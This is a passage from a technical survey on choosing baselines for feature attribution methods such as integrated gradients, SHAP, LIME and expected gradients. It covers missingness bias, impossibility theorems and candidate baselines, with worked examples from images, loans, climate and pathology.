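Chen and colleagues ran one experiment for each position. In the experiment for the model, they predicted loan defaults and set up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, in order of their scores. The predicted risk fell much further when the order came from marginal scores. However, the design made this result almost inevitable. For a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its weight times its difference from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to the average. Because the test used the same reference value as the method,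 it shows little more than that marginal scores predict the effect of that particular change.

Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, improved the marginal scores. Someone who wants to learn about biology can therefore change the model instead of changing how removed features are replaced.

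Covert and colleagues favour conditional replacement because, they argue, it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the rules of probability. There is also a security argument. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP, and a later finding that conditional replacement can reveal those features. (LIME, another perturbation-based method, switches regions on and off at random and fits a linear model to the outputs.) Such manipulation can work because marginal replacement runs the model on inputs that never occur, where a dishonest developer can make it behave however they like. Conditional scores depend only on the model's behaviour on realistic inputs.

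For the same reason, models that agree on realistic inputs get the same conditional scores. In the copying example, the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give the same output on every input that occurs, so each gets conditional scores of (0.5, 0.5). Marginal replacement gives them (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) respectively. An engineer needs the marginal scores to decide which sensor the system can do without.

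Conditional replacement is also hard to carry out, because it requires the distribution of the absent features given every possible set of remaining ones. Sundararajan and Najmi tried the obvious shortcut of averaging over the training examples that match the input on the remaining features. If every value in the input is unique, as is common with continuous measurements, no other example matches once a single feature is fixed. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model computes.

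One demonstration of the problem used records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The linear model used only three of the features, but the conditional scores for the other seven were not zero. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten scores identical. Counting near matches as matches reduced the problem, but the scores then depended on how near a match had to be, and the method gives no rule for choosing that threshold.

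Marginal replacement or a stated baseline is the better default for most explanations of a model, and Chen and colleagues also think that being true to the model suits most uses. Conditional replacement fits questions about the world that produced the data, provided the distribution can be estimated well.

### Many Shapley values

People often justify SHAP with a theorem that the Shapley value is the only fair way to divide a payoff, given a few axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function. Different value functions give different scores, and each set of scores is the unique Shapley value for its own value function.

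"Marginal" can mean drawing all the absent features together from one real example or drawing each from a separate example. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, with equal chance, and the model multiplies them. When both are absent, the average output is 0.5 if they are drawn from the same example and 0.25 if they are drawn from separate ones. At the input (1, 1), each feature's score is therefore 0.25 with the first method and 0.375 with the second.

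Sundararajan and Najmi respond by stating the axioms in terms of the model instead of the value function. They prove that the single-baseline version is the only method that satisfies a set of five such axioms, one of which requires a score of zero for any feature the model doesn't use. IG is the only method that satisfies a slightly different set. Like the uniqueness results for IG's path, these theorems take the baseline as given. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that picking a baseline is a burden on the user, and suggest averaging over many baselines when no single choice stands out.

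### Missingness bias

Unlike the simple formula used as the model so far, image classifiers do not return a sensible answer for every input. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval region is uncovered on a plain canvas, a network may classify it as a balloon. Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for the general problem, in which the values used to fill removed regions push the network towards particular classes.

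The experiments described earlier compared ResNet-50, which has 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes. ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes when the same share of patches was dropped.

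Jain and colleagues tried filling the patches with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, but the results were much the same as with black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but didn't remove it. People could still roughly recognise photographs that were blurred all over, so a blurred region isn't really absent.

The bias carries over into attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength, and compared the top-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. For ViT-S, they agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were dropped instead of filled with a colour.

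They then removed the top-scoring patches and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, the network's own LIME explanations did no better than random ones. On ViT-S, removing the patches that its own explanations scored highest changed the predictions fastest. Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the patches blacked out made its explanations distinguishable from random ones, but it produced a different network from the one that needed explaining.

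Part of ViT-S's advantage comes from the transformer itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of dropping them, ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50. Dropping the patches reduced the bias further.

Later work shows that masking can bias transformers too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* describes a transformer, trained on brain scans, that correctly predicts "tumour" on a full scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas, even though the tumour is still visible. XGBoost, a decision-tree method with built-in support for missing values, sometimes showed more bias when it used that support than when the missing values were replaced with averages.

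MCal, the remedy proposed there, leaves the model unchanged and adds one linear layer to its outputs. If z is the list of class scores for an altered input, the corrected scores are Wz + b. Sridhar, Xue and Wong, who developed MCal, fit W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction on the full input. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of features removed. In tests on medical images, medical exam questions and patient records, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. LIME and SHAP also gave better rankings on the corrected brain-scan model. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial effect in the outputs.

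That conclusion depends on the measure of bias, which compares how often the model predicts each class on full and altered inputs. A model that guessed at random in the right proportions would show no bias by this measure. The training target is also questionable, because the correction learns to restore the original prediction even when the missing patches contained the tumour and the model should become less confident in "tumour". MCal needs little compute and works on models that outsiders can't retrain, provided they can see the class scores, but it could hide some of the real effects that attribution is meant to measure.

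### What no baseline can fix

Even if a filling caused no such bias, a large class of methods would still be unreliable for predicting what happens when a feature changes slightly, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves. People often use attributions for this purpose. For example, a refused applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help.

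The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. If the baseline is a distribution, completeness uses the model's average output over that distribution. Linear means that if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. IG and marginal SHAP have both properties.

The first assumption is that the baseline has some chance of lying outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black image almost always does. The second is that the possible models include piecewise linear functions that can match any given behaviour near the input, a condition that ordinary ReLU networks meet.

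The core of the proof fits in one dimension. With a single feature at x = 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Consider four models, each with an output of 0 at the baseline:

| Model's output from x = 0 to x = 1 | Score | Behaviour near x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | rising |
| rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 | 1 | falling |
| rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there | 1 | flat |
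| falls to −1 at x = 0.5, then rises to 0 | 0 | rising |

A feature can have a score of 1 whether the output is rising, falling or flat near the input, and a feature with a score of 0 can still affect the output. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model can be a sum of such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

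It follows that no rule for reading the scores can reliably beat guessing. For any rule that classifies models as rising or falling, the lowest success rate on any rising model and the lowest success rate on any falling model add up to at most 1, which a coin flip achieves.

The theorem shows that attribution methods fail if they satisfy its requirements, as IG and marginal SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion or RISE, whose scores for the rectangle don't add up to 6. It also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, which Sundararajan and Najmi show is not linear in the model. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

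The theorem concerns the worst possible model, and trained networks may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection partly with a simple family of models, axⁿ − x with a random a. For baselines in a certain range, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and argues that scoring groups of features instead of single ones can avoid the problem.

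They also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. The task was to predict how the output would respond when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and IG were close to guessing in almost every case. IG did somewhat better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, the average of the rescaled tabular data, but it was often close to guessing with either baseline. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

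The theorem applies to black, blurred, average and training-data baselines when the question is about small changes to the input. Switching between them changes which comparison the scores describe, but without further knowledge of the model, it can't make the scores a reliable guide to the model's behaviour near the input. The theorem doesn't invalidate the comparison itself. In the one-feature example, a score of 1 correctly gives the difference between the outputs at 1 and at 0.

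Someone who needs to know how small input changes affect a model's output can make those changes and rerun the model, which requires no baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate how many runs this takes for ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, given a model whose output can't change too steeply. If changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

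## Candidate baselines and what each assumes

Haug and colleagues classify the many candidate baselines by two properties. A baseline is static if it is the same for every input, like a black image, and dynamic if it can change with the input, like a blurred copy of each photograph. It is deterministic if recomputing it for the same input always gives the same result, and stochastic if the result can vary.

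| Baseline | Value of a missing feature | Static or dynamic | Deterministic or stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | one fixed value | static | deterministic |
| Dataset mean | its average value | static | deterministic |
| Maximum distance | the valid value furthest from its own | dynamic | deterministic |
| Blur | an average of its surroundings | dynamic | deterministic |
| Uniform noise | any valid value, all equally likely | dynamic | stochastic |
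| Gaussian noise | its own value plus random noise | dynamic | stochastic |
| Training distribution | its value in a random training example | static | stochastic |

The table classifies blur differently from Haug and colleagues, who call it stochastic. A fixed blur filter gives the same result every time on a given photograph. Columns in tabular data have no natural neighbours, so Haug and colleagues blurred 1,000 different orderings of the columns and averaged the results, which may explain their label. Calling uniform noise dynamic is also debatable, since the noise doesn't depend on the input and a user could draw it once and reuse it.

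With a static baseline, the attributions for two photographs explain differences from the same starting point, so a user can compare their totals. Two people using a stochastic baseline can get different attribution maps for the same photograph unless they use the same random numbers or average over many draws.

### Constants and averages

A constant baseline assumes that one value always means "nothing here". Black means that in the margins of a handwritten digit, but on a killer whale it is part of the animal. The assumption fits some tabular data even less well. Haug and colleagues give the example of a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, where zero is the first category. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out a different problem with yes/no features in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*. With a baseline of zero, every "no" coded as 0 gets a score of zero. A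 lender's model could refuse people because they have no guarantor, and that feature would still get a score of zero.

Analysts often rescale each column so that its mean is zero, which makes the zero baseline equal to the dataset mean. Using this baseline assumes that an unknown feature is a typical one. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) applies it to a linear model, where the output is the sum of each feature xᵢ times a weight wᵢ. The score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the feature's mean, then shows how much each feature's departure from the average changed the prediction.

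However, the average input may not resemble any real one. If half the patients in a dataset smoke, the average input has a smoking value of 0.5, while every real patient has a value of 0 or 1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that the mean state of the atmosphere may be a poor baseline for a model trained on real states if that mean never occurs, which is common when there are many variables. Averaging thousands of varied photographs gives something close to a single colour, so for images the dataset mean has much the same faults as a constant baseline.

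### Baselines built from the input or from noise

The maximum distance baseline addresses a flaw in constant-colour baselines, which give no attribution to pixels of the same colour. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues replace each pixel value with the valid value furthest from it. On a scale from 0 to 255, 100 becomes 255 and 200 becomes 0. Every value changes by at least 128, so no pixel matches its baseline. But the result is a harsh negative of the photograph with many outlines intact, and they concede that it contains too much information to represent missingness. The baseline also sends nearly identical values to opposite extremes, since 127 becomes 255 and 128 becomes 0.

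For tabular data, Haug and colleagues define this baseline as the real observation furthest from the input, which may well be an outlier. In their tests on five datasets, the resulting attributions were often barely better than random ones, if at all.

A blurred baseline assumes that fine detail carries the information and broad patches of colour are background, which fits the intuition that a very blurry picture has something missing. But a pixel in a plain blue sky hardly changes when averaged with its neighbours, so it gets little attribution, while the edge of a feather changes a lot and can get much more. If a network recognises goldfinches mainly by a large patch of yellow, a blurred baseline keeps most of the yellow, and the attributions will understate its importance. More blur removes more of the colour but also brings the baseline closer to a constant. Haug and colleagues found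 that constant and blurred baselines performed almost identically on their tabular data.

Uniform noise assumes that a missing feature could have any valid value. A single noisy image will match some pixels of the photograph by chance, and those pixels get almost no attribution, leaving specks in the map. Averaging over many noisy images removes the specks but can't make the values realistic. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) computed Shapley values for a model that predicts whether an adult earns over $50,000 a year. More than 90% of people in the data have no capital gains, while almost every uniformly drawn person has some. The model gave the random people an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.24 for real ones. The explanation of one person's low score then put −0.79 on capital gains, far more than on any other feature, although having none is ordinary.

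Gaussian noise centred on the input gives a grainy copy of the photograph. The user chooses the noise strength, σ. When σ is small, the copy still shows the goldfinch clearly, so the attributions account only for the difference in score between the clean picture and a slightly grainy one. As σ grows, the noise dominates, and the baseline approaches uniform noise if its values stay within the valid range.

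A second kind of Gaussian baseline does not depend on the input. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) draws noise with the mean and variance of the training data, for a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. This noise has the general statistics of a recording but not its patterns over time, whereas a baseline of zeros represents no signal. Because the two kinds of Gaussian baseline make different assumptions, users need to specify the centre and spread of the noise.

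### Expected gradients

Another option is to take the missing values from real data. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data. If p_D is the density of D, the score of feature i is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \left[(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right] p_D(x')\,dx'$$

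The inner integral gives every position α between 0 and 1 the same weight, so it is an average over a uniformly random position on the path. The outer integral is an average over random baselines. An average of averages like this one equals a single average over random pairs of a baseline and a position:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

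This means that nobody has to compute a whole path for each baseline. Software can draw k random pairs, compute one gradient for each and take the average:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (x_i - x'^{\,j}_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'^{\,j} + \alpha^j(x - x'^{\,j})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The exact scores add up to the output on the input minus the average output over the baselines.

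Averaging the attributions is different from running IG once from the average baseline. For the same 2-by-3 rectangle, suppose the two baselines are 0 by 0 and 4 by 6. Their average is 2 by 3, which is the input itself, so IG from the average gives both sides zero. IG gives each side 3 from the first baseline and −9 from the second, which expected gradients averages to −3. The total of −6 is correct because the input has an area of 6 and the baselines have an average area of 12.

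Expected gradients converges more slowly than IG for two reasons. First, IG uses evenly spaced points, while expected gradients uses random ones, and halving the typical error takes four times as many random points. In the earlier ReLU example with a baseline of 0, each random point gives x a score of either 2 or 0, and the correct score is 1. With 25 points the typical error is 0.2, compared with 0.04 for IG with 25 steps. Second, expected gradients also draws its baselines at random. For a linear model, a single gradient gives IG exactly, but the expected gradients result still depends on which training examples were drawn.

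Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients for training, where slow convergence matters less. They penalise a network if its attributions have an undesirable property, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. Ordinary IG would take tens or hundreds of extra gradients per step, but with expected gradients one random pair per example was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. Someone explaining a single photograph doesn't get this benefit, and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples for each map.

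On a synthetic dataset with correlated features, expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 measures of whether the method found the important features. The margins were small, for example 3.73 against 3.67 on a measure where random attributions scored 0.03. Erion and colleagues report a very low p-value for this result, but they computed it as if the 18 measures were independent tests, and many are close variants of one another.

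Averaging over baselines can also hide a feature's effect, because positive and negative scores cancel. The rectangle's width scores 3 from the baseline (0, 0) and −3 from (4, 0), so its average score is zero and the width appears not to matter. Merrick and Taly found a real case in a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. Compared with the whole dataset, the hour of the day had an average Shapley score of 3, and the temperature had an average of 47. Yet in over 60% of the individual comparisons, the hour had the largest score of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. They advise users to look at the spread of the scores before trusting the mean, and to group baselines that give similar explanations.

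They also found a large sampling error with 100 baselines. The 95% confidence interval for the hour's score ran from −36 to 15, compared with 0 to 5 for the full test set.

### The link to SmoothGrad

Expected gradients with Gaussian noise closely resembles SmoothGrad, an older method by Daniel Smilkov and colleagues. That method smooths gradient maps by averaging the maps computed from several noisy copies of an image. Sturmfels and colleagues compare expected gradients with a version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input.

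If the baseline is the input plus noise, then x′ = x + ε, where ε is drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The difference x − x′ is −ε, and the point at position α on the path is

$$x' + \alpha(x - x') = x + \varepsilon - \alpha\varepsilon = x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$$

Putting both into the formula for expected gradients gives the first line below, and the second is SmoothGrad:

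$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Sturmfels and colleagues print the first formula without the minus sign. Both methods average gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, but they differ in two ways. SmoothGrad always measures the gradient with the full noise added, which is the α = 0 end of the path, while expected gradients uses random amounts of the noise. SmoothGrad also multiplies the gradient by the noisy pixel, while expected gradients multiplies it by the noise alone, with its sign reversed.

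Despite the similar formulas, the choice of multiplier can change the attributions substantially. In a linear model the gradient is a constant weight wᵢ, so SmoothGrad gives wᵢxᵢ, the same as gradient-times-input, while expected gradients gives zero for every feature because the noise averages out. Zero is correct for this baseline, since adding symmetric noise doesn't change a linear model's average output. A baseline centred on the input may therefore leave little difference in output to attribute.

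Sturmfels and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that the link may explain why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. Independent noise breaks up the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can't use one pixel as a proxy for its neighbours.

### Four baselines for one climate map

All the candidates so far try to represent missing information in general. A user can instead choose a baseline for the sake of a particular comparison. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. Given a map of one year's temperatures, it estimates the global average temperature due to outside influences such as greenhouse gases and volcanoes, and has to ignore chance variation such as El Niño. For the 2022 map from one simulation, it estimated 15.4°C. They explained this estimate with four baselines:

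| Baseline | Output on baseline | Total to divide | Where the largest scores fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | the tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

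With the zero baseline, the scores explain why the Earth isn't at freezing point, which is mostly because of the heat in the tropics. With the 1850–1880 baseline, they explain the warming since that period, and the Himalayas become important although they hardly mattered with the zero baseline. The 2025 map had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific, so it differed greatly from 2022 there, but the region got little attribution when 2025 was the baseline. This suggests that the network had learned to ignore such patterns.

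IG and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore warn against comparing two methods that use different baselines, since the methods may seem to disagree because their baselines define different questions.

### A neutral point on the decision boundary

When a model's output leads to a yes-or-no decision, Izzo and colleagues want the model's output on the baseline to be exactly at the decision threshold. If a bank refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 0.5, the scores should explain what moved an applicant's predicted risk away from 0.5. This conflicts with the advice that the output on the baseline should be near zero. In this example, zero isn't neutral because it is a confident prediction that the applicant will repay.

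Many applicants would have a risk of exactly 0.5, so Izzo and colleagues add a rule for choosing among them. For a model with a single layer, they choose one number p between 0 and 1 for all features. They set each feature that raises the output to its p-quantile in the data, and each feature that lowers the output to its (1 − p)-quantile. If debt raises the risk and income lowers it, p = 0.3 gives an applicant with debt at the 30th percentile and income at the 70th. Raising p from 0 to 1 raises the predicted risk continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so the risk must equal 0.5 at some p.

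Networks with several layers don't have this simple order. Izzo and colleagues treat each unit as a small model and work backwards from the output, finding the neutral input for each unit in turn. This produces many baselines. A network with two hidden layers of ten units and a single output needs 100, and a third hidden layer of ten raises this to 1,000. The network uses all of them at once, in different copies of its units, so the bank couldn't describe a single neutral applicant.

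In tests by Izzo and colleagues on 100 synthetic datasets and on records of credit card clients, only the neutral baseline made the model's confidence fall steadily to zero as features were removed. Confidence ends at zero by design, because the model outputs 0.5 for an input made up entirely of neutral values. When they instead ranked features by importance and retrained the model without the top ones, baselines drawn from the data did best on the synthetic datasets and the neutral baseline did best on the credit card records.

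*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) also derives the baseline from the model, by learning a baseline value for each feature. On handwritten digits, the learned baselines gave more accurate Shapley values than other baselines. The comparison used a decision tree built so that the correct Shapley values were known.

### Why an apple and not an orange?

With a classifier that has many classes, we can ask why it chose one class rather than another. Apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of "why apple and not orange?" should focus on colour, while an explanation of "why apple?" could reasonably include shape. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) argue that the usual baselines can't make this distinction. The simplest attempt is to explain the apple score minus the orange score, using a black baseline. The orange score probably stays near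 zero as the apple fades in from black, so subtracting it changes almost nothing.

Their baseline is the most similar realistic picture that the classifier would call an orange. For a target class c, it is the image x̃ that minimises

$$\lVert \tilde{x} - x\rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_c(\tilde{x})$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original. R is the probability that the image is realistic, and S_c is the classifier's probability for the target class. Without the realism term, the search could find a meaningless pattern that the classifier assigns to the target class. Using the nearest real orange in the training data as the baseline would avoid that, but it would probably have a different position, size and background, and all those differences would get attributions too.

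Shih and colleagues produce the image with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They include the classifier being explained in the training, so that the generator learns what this classifier classifies as an orange. To explain why a handwritten digit is classified as a 0 and not a 6, their baseline keeps the C-shaped left side, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The attributions then fall on the strokes that distinguish the two digits. IG ignores pixels that match the baseline, which helps here because those are the strokes the two digits share.

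This method requires a second model, the generator, which can make its own mistakes. If the generator also changes the background, the background can get attributions, and if it fails to change a feature that the classifier relies on, that feature gets none. Shih and colleagues also dismiss the training distribution, partly because the average of its images often resembles a single colour. That objection applies to the dataset mean but not to expected gradients, which averages attributions instead of images. As the rectangle shows, the two averages can give quite different results.

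### Opposite-class patches in pathology

Real examples of the other class are easier to use as baselines when their exact position doesn't matter. Pathology slides are so large that classifiers cut them into patches, convert each patch into a list of numbers and combine the patches into one prediction. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) explains a slide with a tumour by comparing its patches with random patches from slides without one. The paper finds the standard baselines unsatisfactory because a list of zeros may mean something unintended to the classifier, the dataset mean leans towards the most common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide.

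They also change what the attributions explain. IG divides up a difference in one output, whereas Contrastive IG divides up the squared distance between all the logits f for the slide and those for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert^2$$

Because the distance is squared, the total score doesn't show whether the classifier moved towards "tumour" or away from it. If only the tumour logit changes and its baseline value is 2, a slide with a logit of 5 and a slide with a logit of −1 both get a total of 9. The individual scores can still show which patches changed the classifier's output.

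On breast cancer slides, with a widely used classifier called CLAM, Contrastive IG scored 0.950 on a test of how soon the highest-scoring patches produce the correct label. IG scored 0.891, and the plain gradient, which has no baseline, scored 0.893. Contrastive IG, IG and expected gradients all used the same opposite-class patches as baselines, so the gain must come from the squared distance. Vu and colleagues give no scores for IG with zeros or the mean, so they support their choice of baseline only by argument.

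### FRInGe: choosing an output instead of an input

A classifier's ideal prediction for an image with no information is easier to specify than the image itself. With C classes and no evidence, each class should get a probability of 1/C. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) takes this uniform prediction as the reference and uses an algorithm to find a matching image.

The algorithm first computes a path from the network's actual prediction to the uniform one. It takes the square root of each probability. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so each prediction becomes a point on a sphere, and the path is the shortest arc between the two points. If there are two classes and the network is 99% confident, the halfway point on the arc is a confidence of about 82%, compared with 74.5% on a straight line between 99% and 50%.

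The algorithm then changes the photograph in small steps so that the network's prediction follows this route. It limits how far the prediction and the pixels can move in each step and favours smooth changes to the image. Finally, it adds up the gradients of the class logit along the series of images, much as IG does along its straight line.

The attributions add up to the logit on the photograph minus the logit on the last image in the series, so the last image is still a baseline, though the user doesn't choose it directly. The prediction on that image may not be uniform, because the limits on each step can keep the algorithm from getting there. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore report the gap from uniform separately from the usual completeness error.

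Many images could produce a uniform prediction, and some of them would be as poor a baseline as Sundararajan and colleagues' altered microscope. FRInGe guards against such images by favoring smooth changes. Without this preference, the algorithm made speckled changes and the attributions scored worse on most measures. The baseline thus depends on both the uniform prediction and an assumption about what images should look like. Martino and Tschiatschek say that other kinds of data would need their own version of this assumption.

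In a comparison with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers, FRInGe had the best average on five of the six in an insertion test that checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the network's confidence. Blur IG did best on the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, perhaps because those tests also blurred the pixels.

### One neutral baseline or many questions?

FRInGe's default reference follows a tradition of looking for one neutral baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues thought that most deep networks have a natural one, an input on which the network makes a neutral prediction. A single baseline is practical because readers of an attribution map would not need to ask what the image was compared with.

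Merrick and Taly reject the search for a reference without information and want the person asking for the explanation to choose the references. If software marks a student's essay B+, for example, the student probably wants to know what separated it from the essays marked A−, and a comparison with all essays would answer a different question. They make the same point with a loan model that gave a rejected applicant a default risk of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt ratio each had an attribution score of 0.00. When the comparison included only accepted applicants, they scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest score both times, but only the second comparison suggests that the other three features contributed to the rejection.

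Philosophy and psychology offer some support for this view. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review by Tim Miller, who follows Peter Lipton in holding that an explanation always answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", even if nobody states Q. A black baseline supplies a Q, even though nobody asked for that comparison.

Mamalakis and colleagues take a position in between. They want several baselines for regression, where the output is a quantity such as a temperature, but think a single neutral one should suffice for classification, because the classes already define the alternatives. The apple and the orange are a good counterexample, because the list of classes doesn't show which alternative the user has in mind, and a neutral baseline mixes all the alternatives together.

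People who want a neutral baseline also disagree about what "neutral" means. It can mean an output near zero, an output on the decision threshold, or equal probabilities for all classes. With 1,000 classes, equal probabilities are 0.001 each, so the first and third definitions nearly agree. With two classes, equal probabilities are 0.5 each, while an output near zero means the model confidently predicts the other class. Merrick and Taly therefore better explain what attribution scores mean. A neutral baseline is still a reasonable default for users with no particular alternative in mind, but it provides only one of many possible comparisons.

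Letting users choose the baseline also makes it easier for them to mislead. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using the applicant's own age as the baseline age, which limits the explanation to things the applicant can change. But this also guarantees that age gets a score of zero, even if the model discriminates by age. An applicant who sees only the scores can't tell whether the bank chose the baseline to focus on what they can change or to hide discrimination, so a bank that chooses its own baseline should have to disclose it.

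## Judging baselines by looking at attribution maps

The easiest way to choose among these candidates is to explain one photograph with each baseline, compare the attribution maps and pick the baseline whose map best highlights the object. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) does this for IG with uniform and Gaussian noise, and marks the "most coherent" maps in green. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar judgement when they suggested that a black baseline gives cleaner pictures of edges. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues thought that the training data, Gaussian noise and blur all gave reasonable-looking maps, but they compared only four photographs and warn against choosing a baseline this way.

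According to Picard and colleagues, researchers at first tested attribution methods mostly by eye, with considerable confirmation bias. The overview *xAI-CV* (2025) reports that many still do.

### How the display changes the picture

Integrated gradients (IG) gives each pixel three signed scores, one per colour channel, but an attribution map usually shows a single brightness per pixel. To get that brightness, Sturmfels and colleagues add up the three scores, take the absolute value and cap the result at the 99th percentile. Each step can change which map looks best.

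Suppose a pixel has attributions of +5 for red, −5 for green and 0 for blue. They sum to 0, so the pixel looks as dark as one the network doesn't use. Taking absolute values before adding would give 10 and a bright dot. Taking the absolute value after adding hides the direction of the effect, so a leaf that lowered the goldfinch logit by 3 looks the same as a feather that raised it by 3.

The cap stops a few extreme pixels from making everything else look black. In a 300 by 300 pixel photograph, it gives the top 900 pixels the same brightness, even if one of them has a hundred times the score of another.

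Scaling each map to its own range also hides the total change in the logit that the map explains. The photograph's logit might differ by 10 from that of a black baseline and by only 0.1 from that of a slightly grainy copy, yet both maps would run from black to white. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) also rescale their maps, and argue that properties such as completeness don't affect how people perceive the picture. That is probably true, but it means a viewer comparing baselines can't see how much each map explains.

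### The decoy digits

Preferring the map that best highlights the object assumes that the network uses what a person would use. Sturmfels and colleagues use an altered set of handwritten digits to show how this assumption can fail. The top left corner of each image has an intensity of 255y/9, where y is the digit, so it is black for a 0, mid-grey (about 142) for a 5 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

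They then compared two maps. Expected gradients, with the training data as baseline, highlighted the corner. The other came from an edge detector with some smoothing, which marks sharp changes in brightness. It traced the digit neatly, so it better matched what people expect, although it didn't use the network at all.

The same mistake could lead someone to choose the wrong baseline. The corner of an image of a 0 is black, so IG with a black baseline gives it a score of zero, and only the strokes can get any attribution. If the network hardly uses the strokes, their scores will be tiny, but the display will stretch them to full brightness and the viewer will see a well-drawn 0. With the training data as the baseline, most of the comparison images have a brighter corner, so the corner can get the attribution it should, but the map looks worse.

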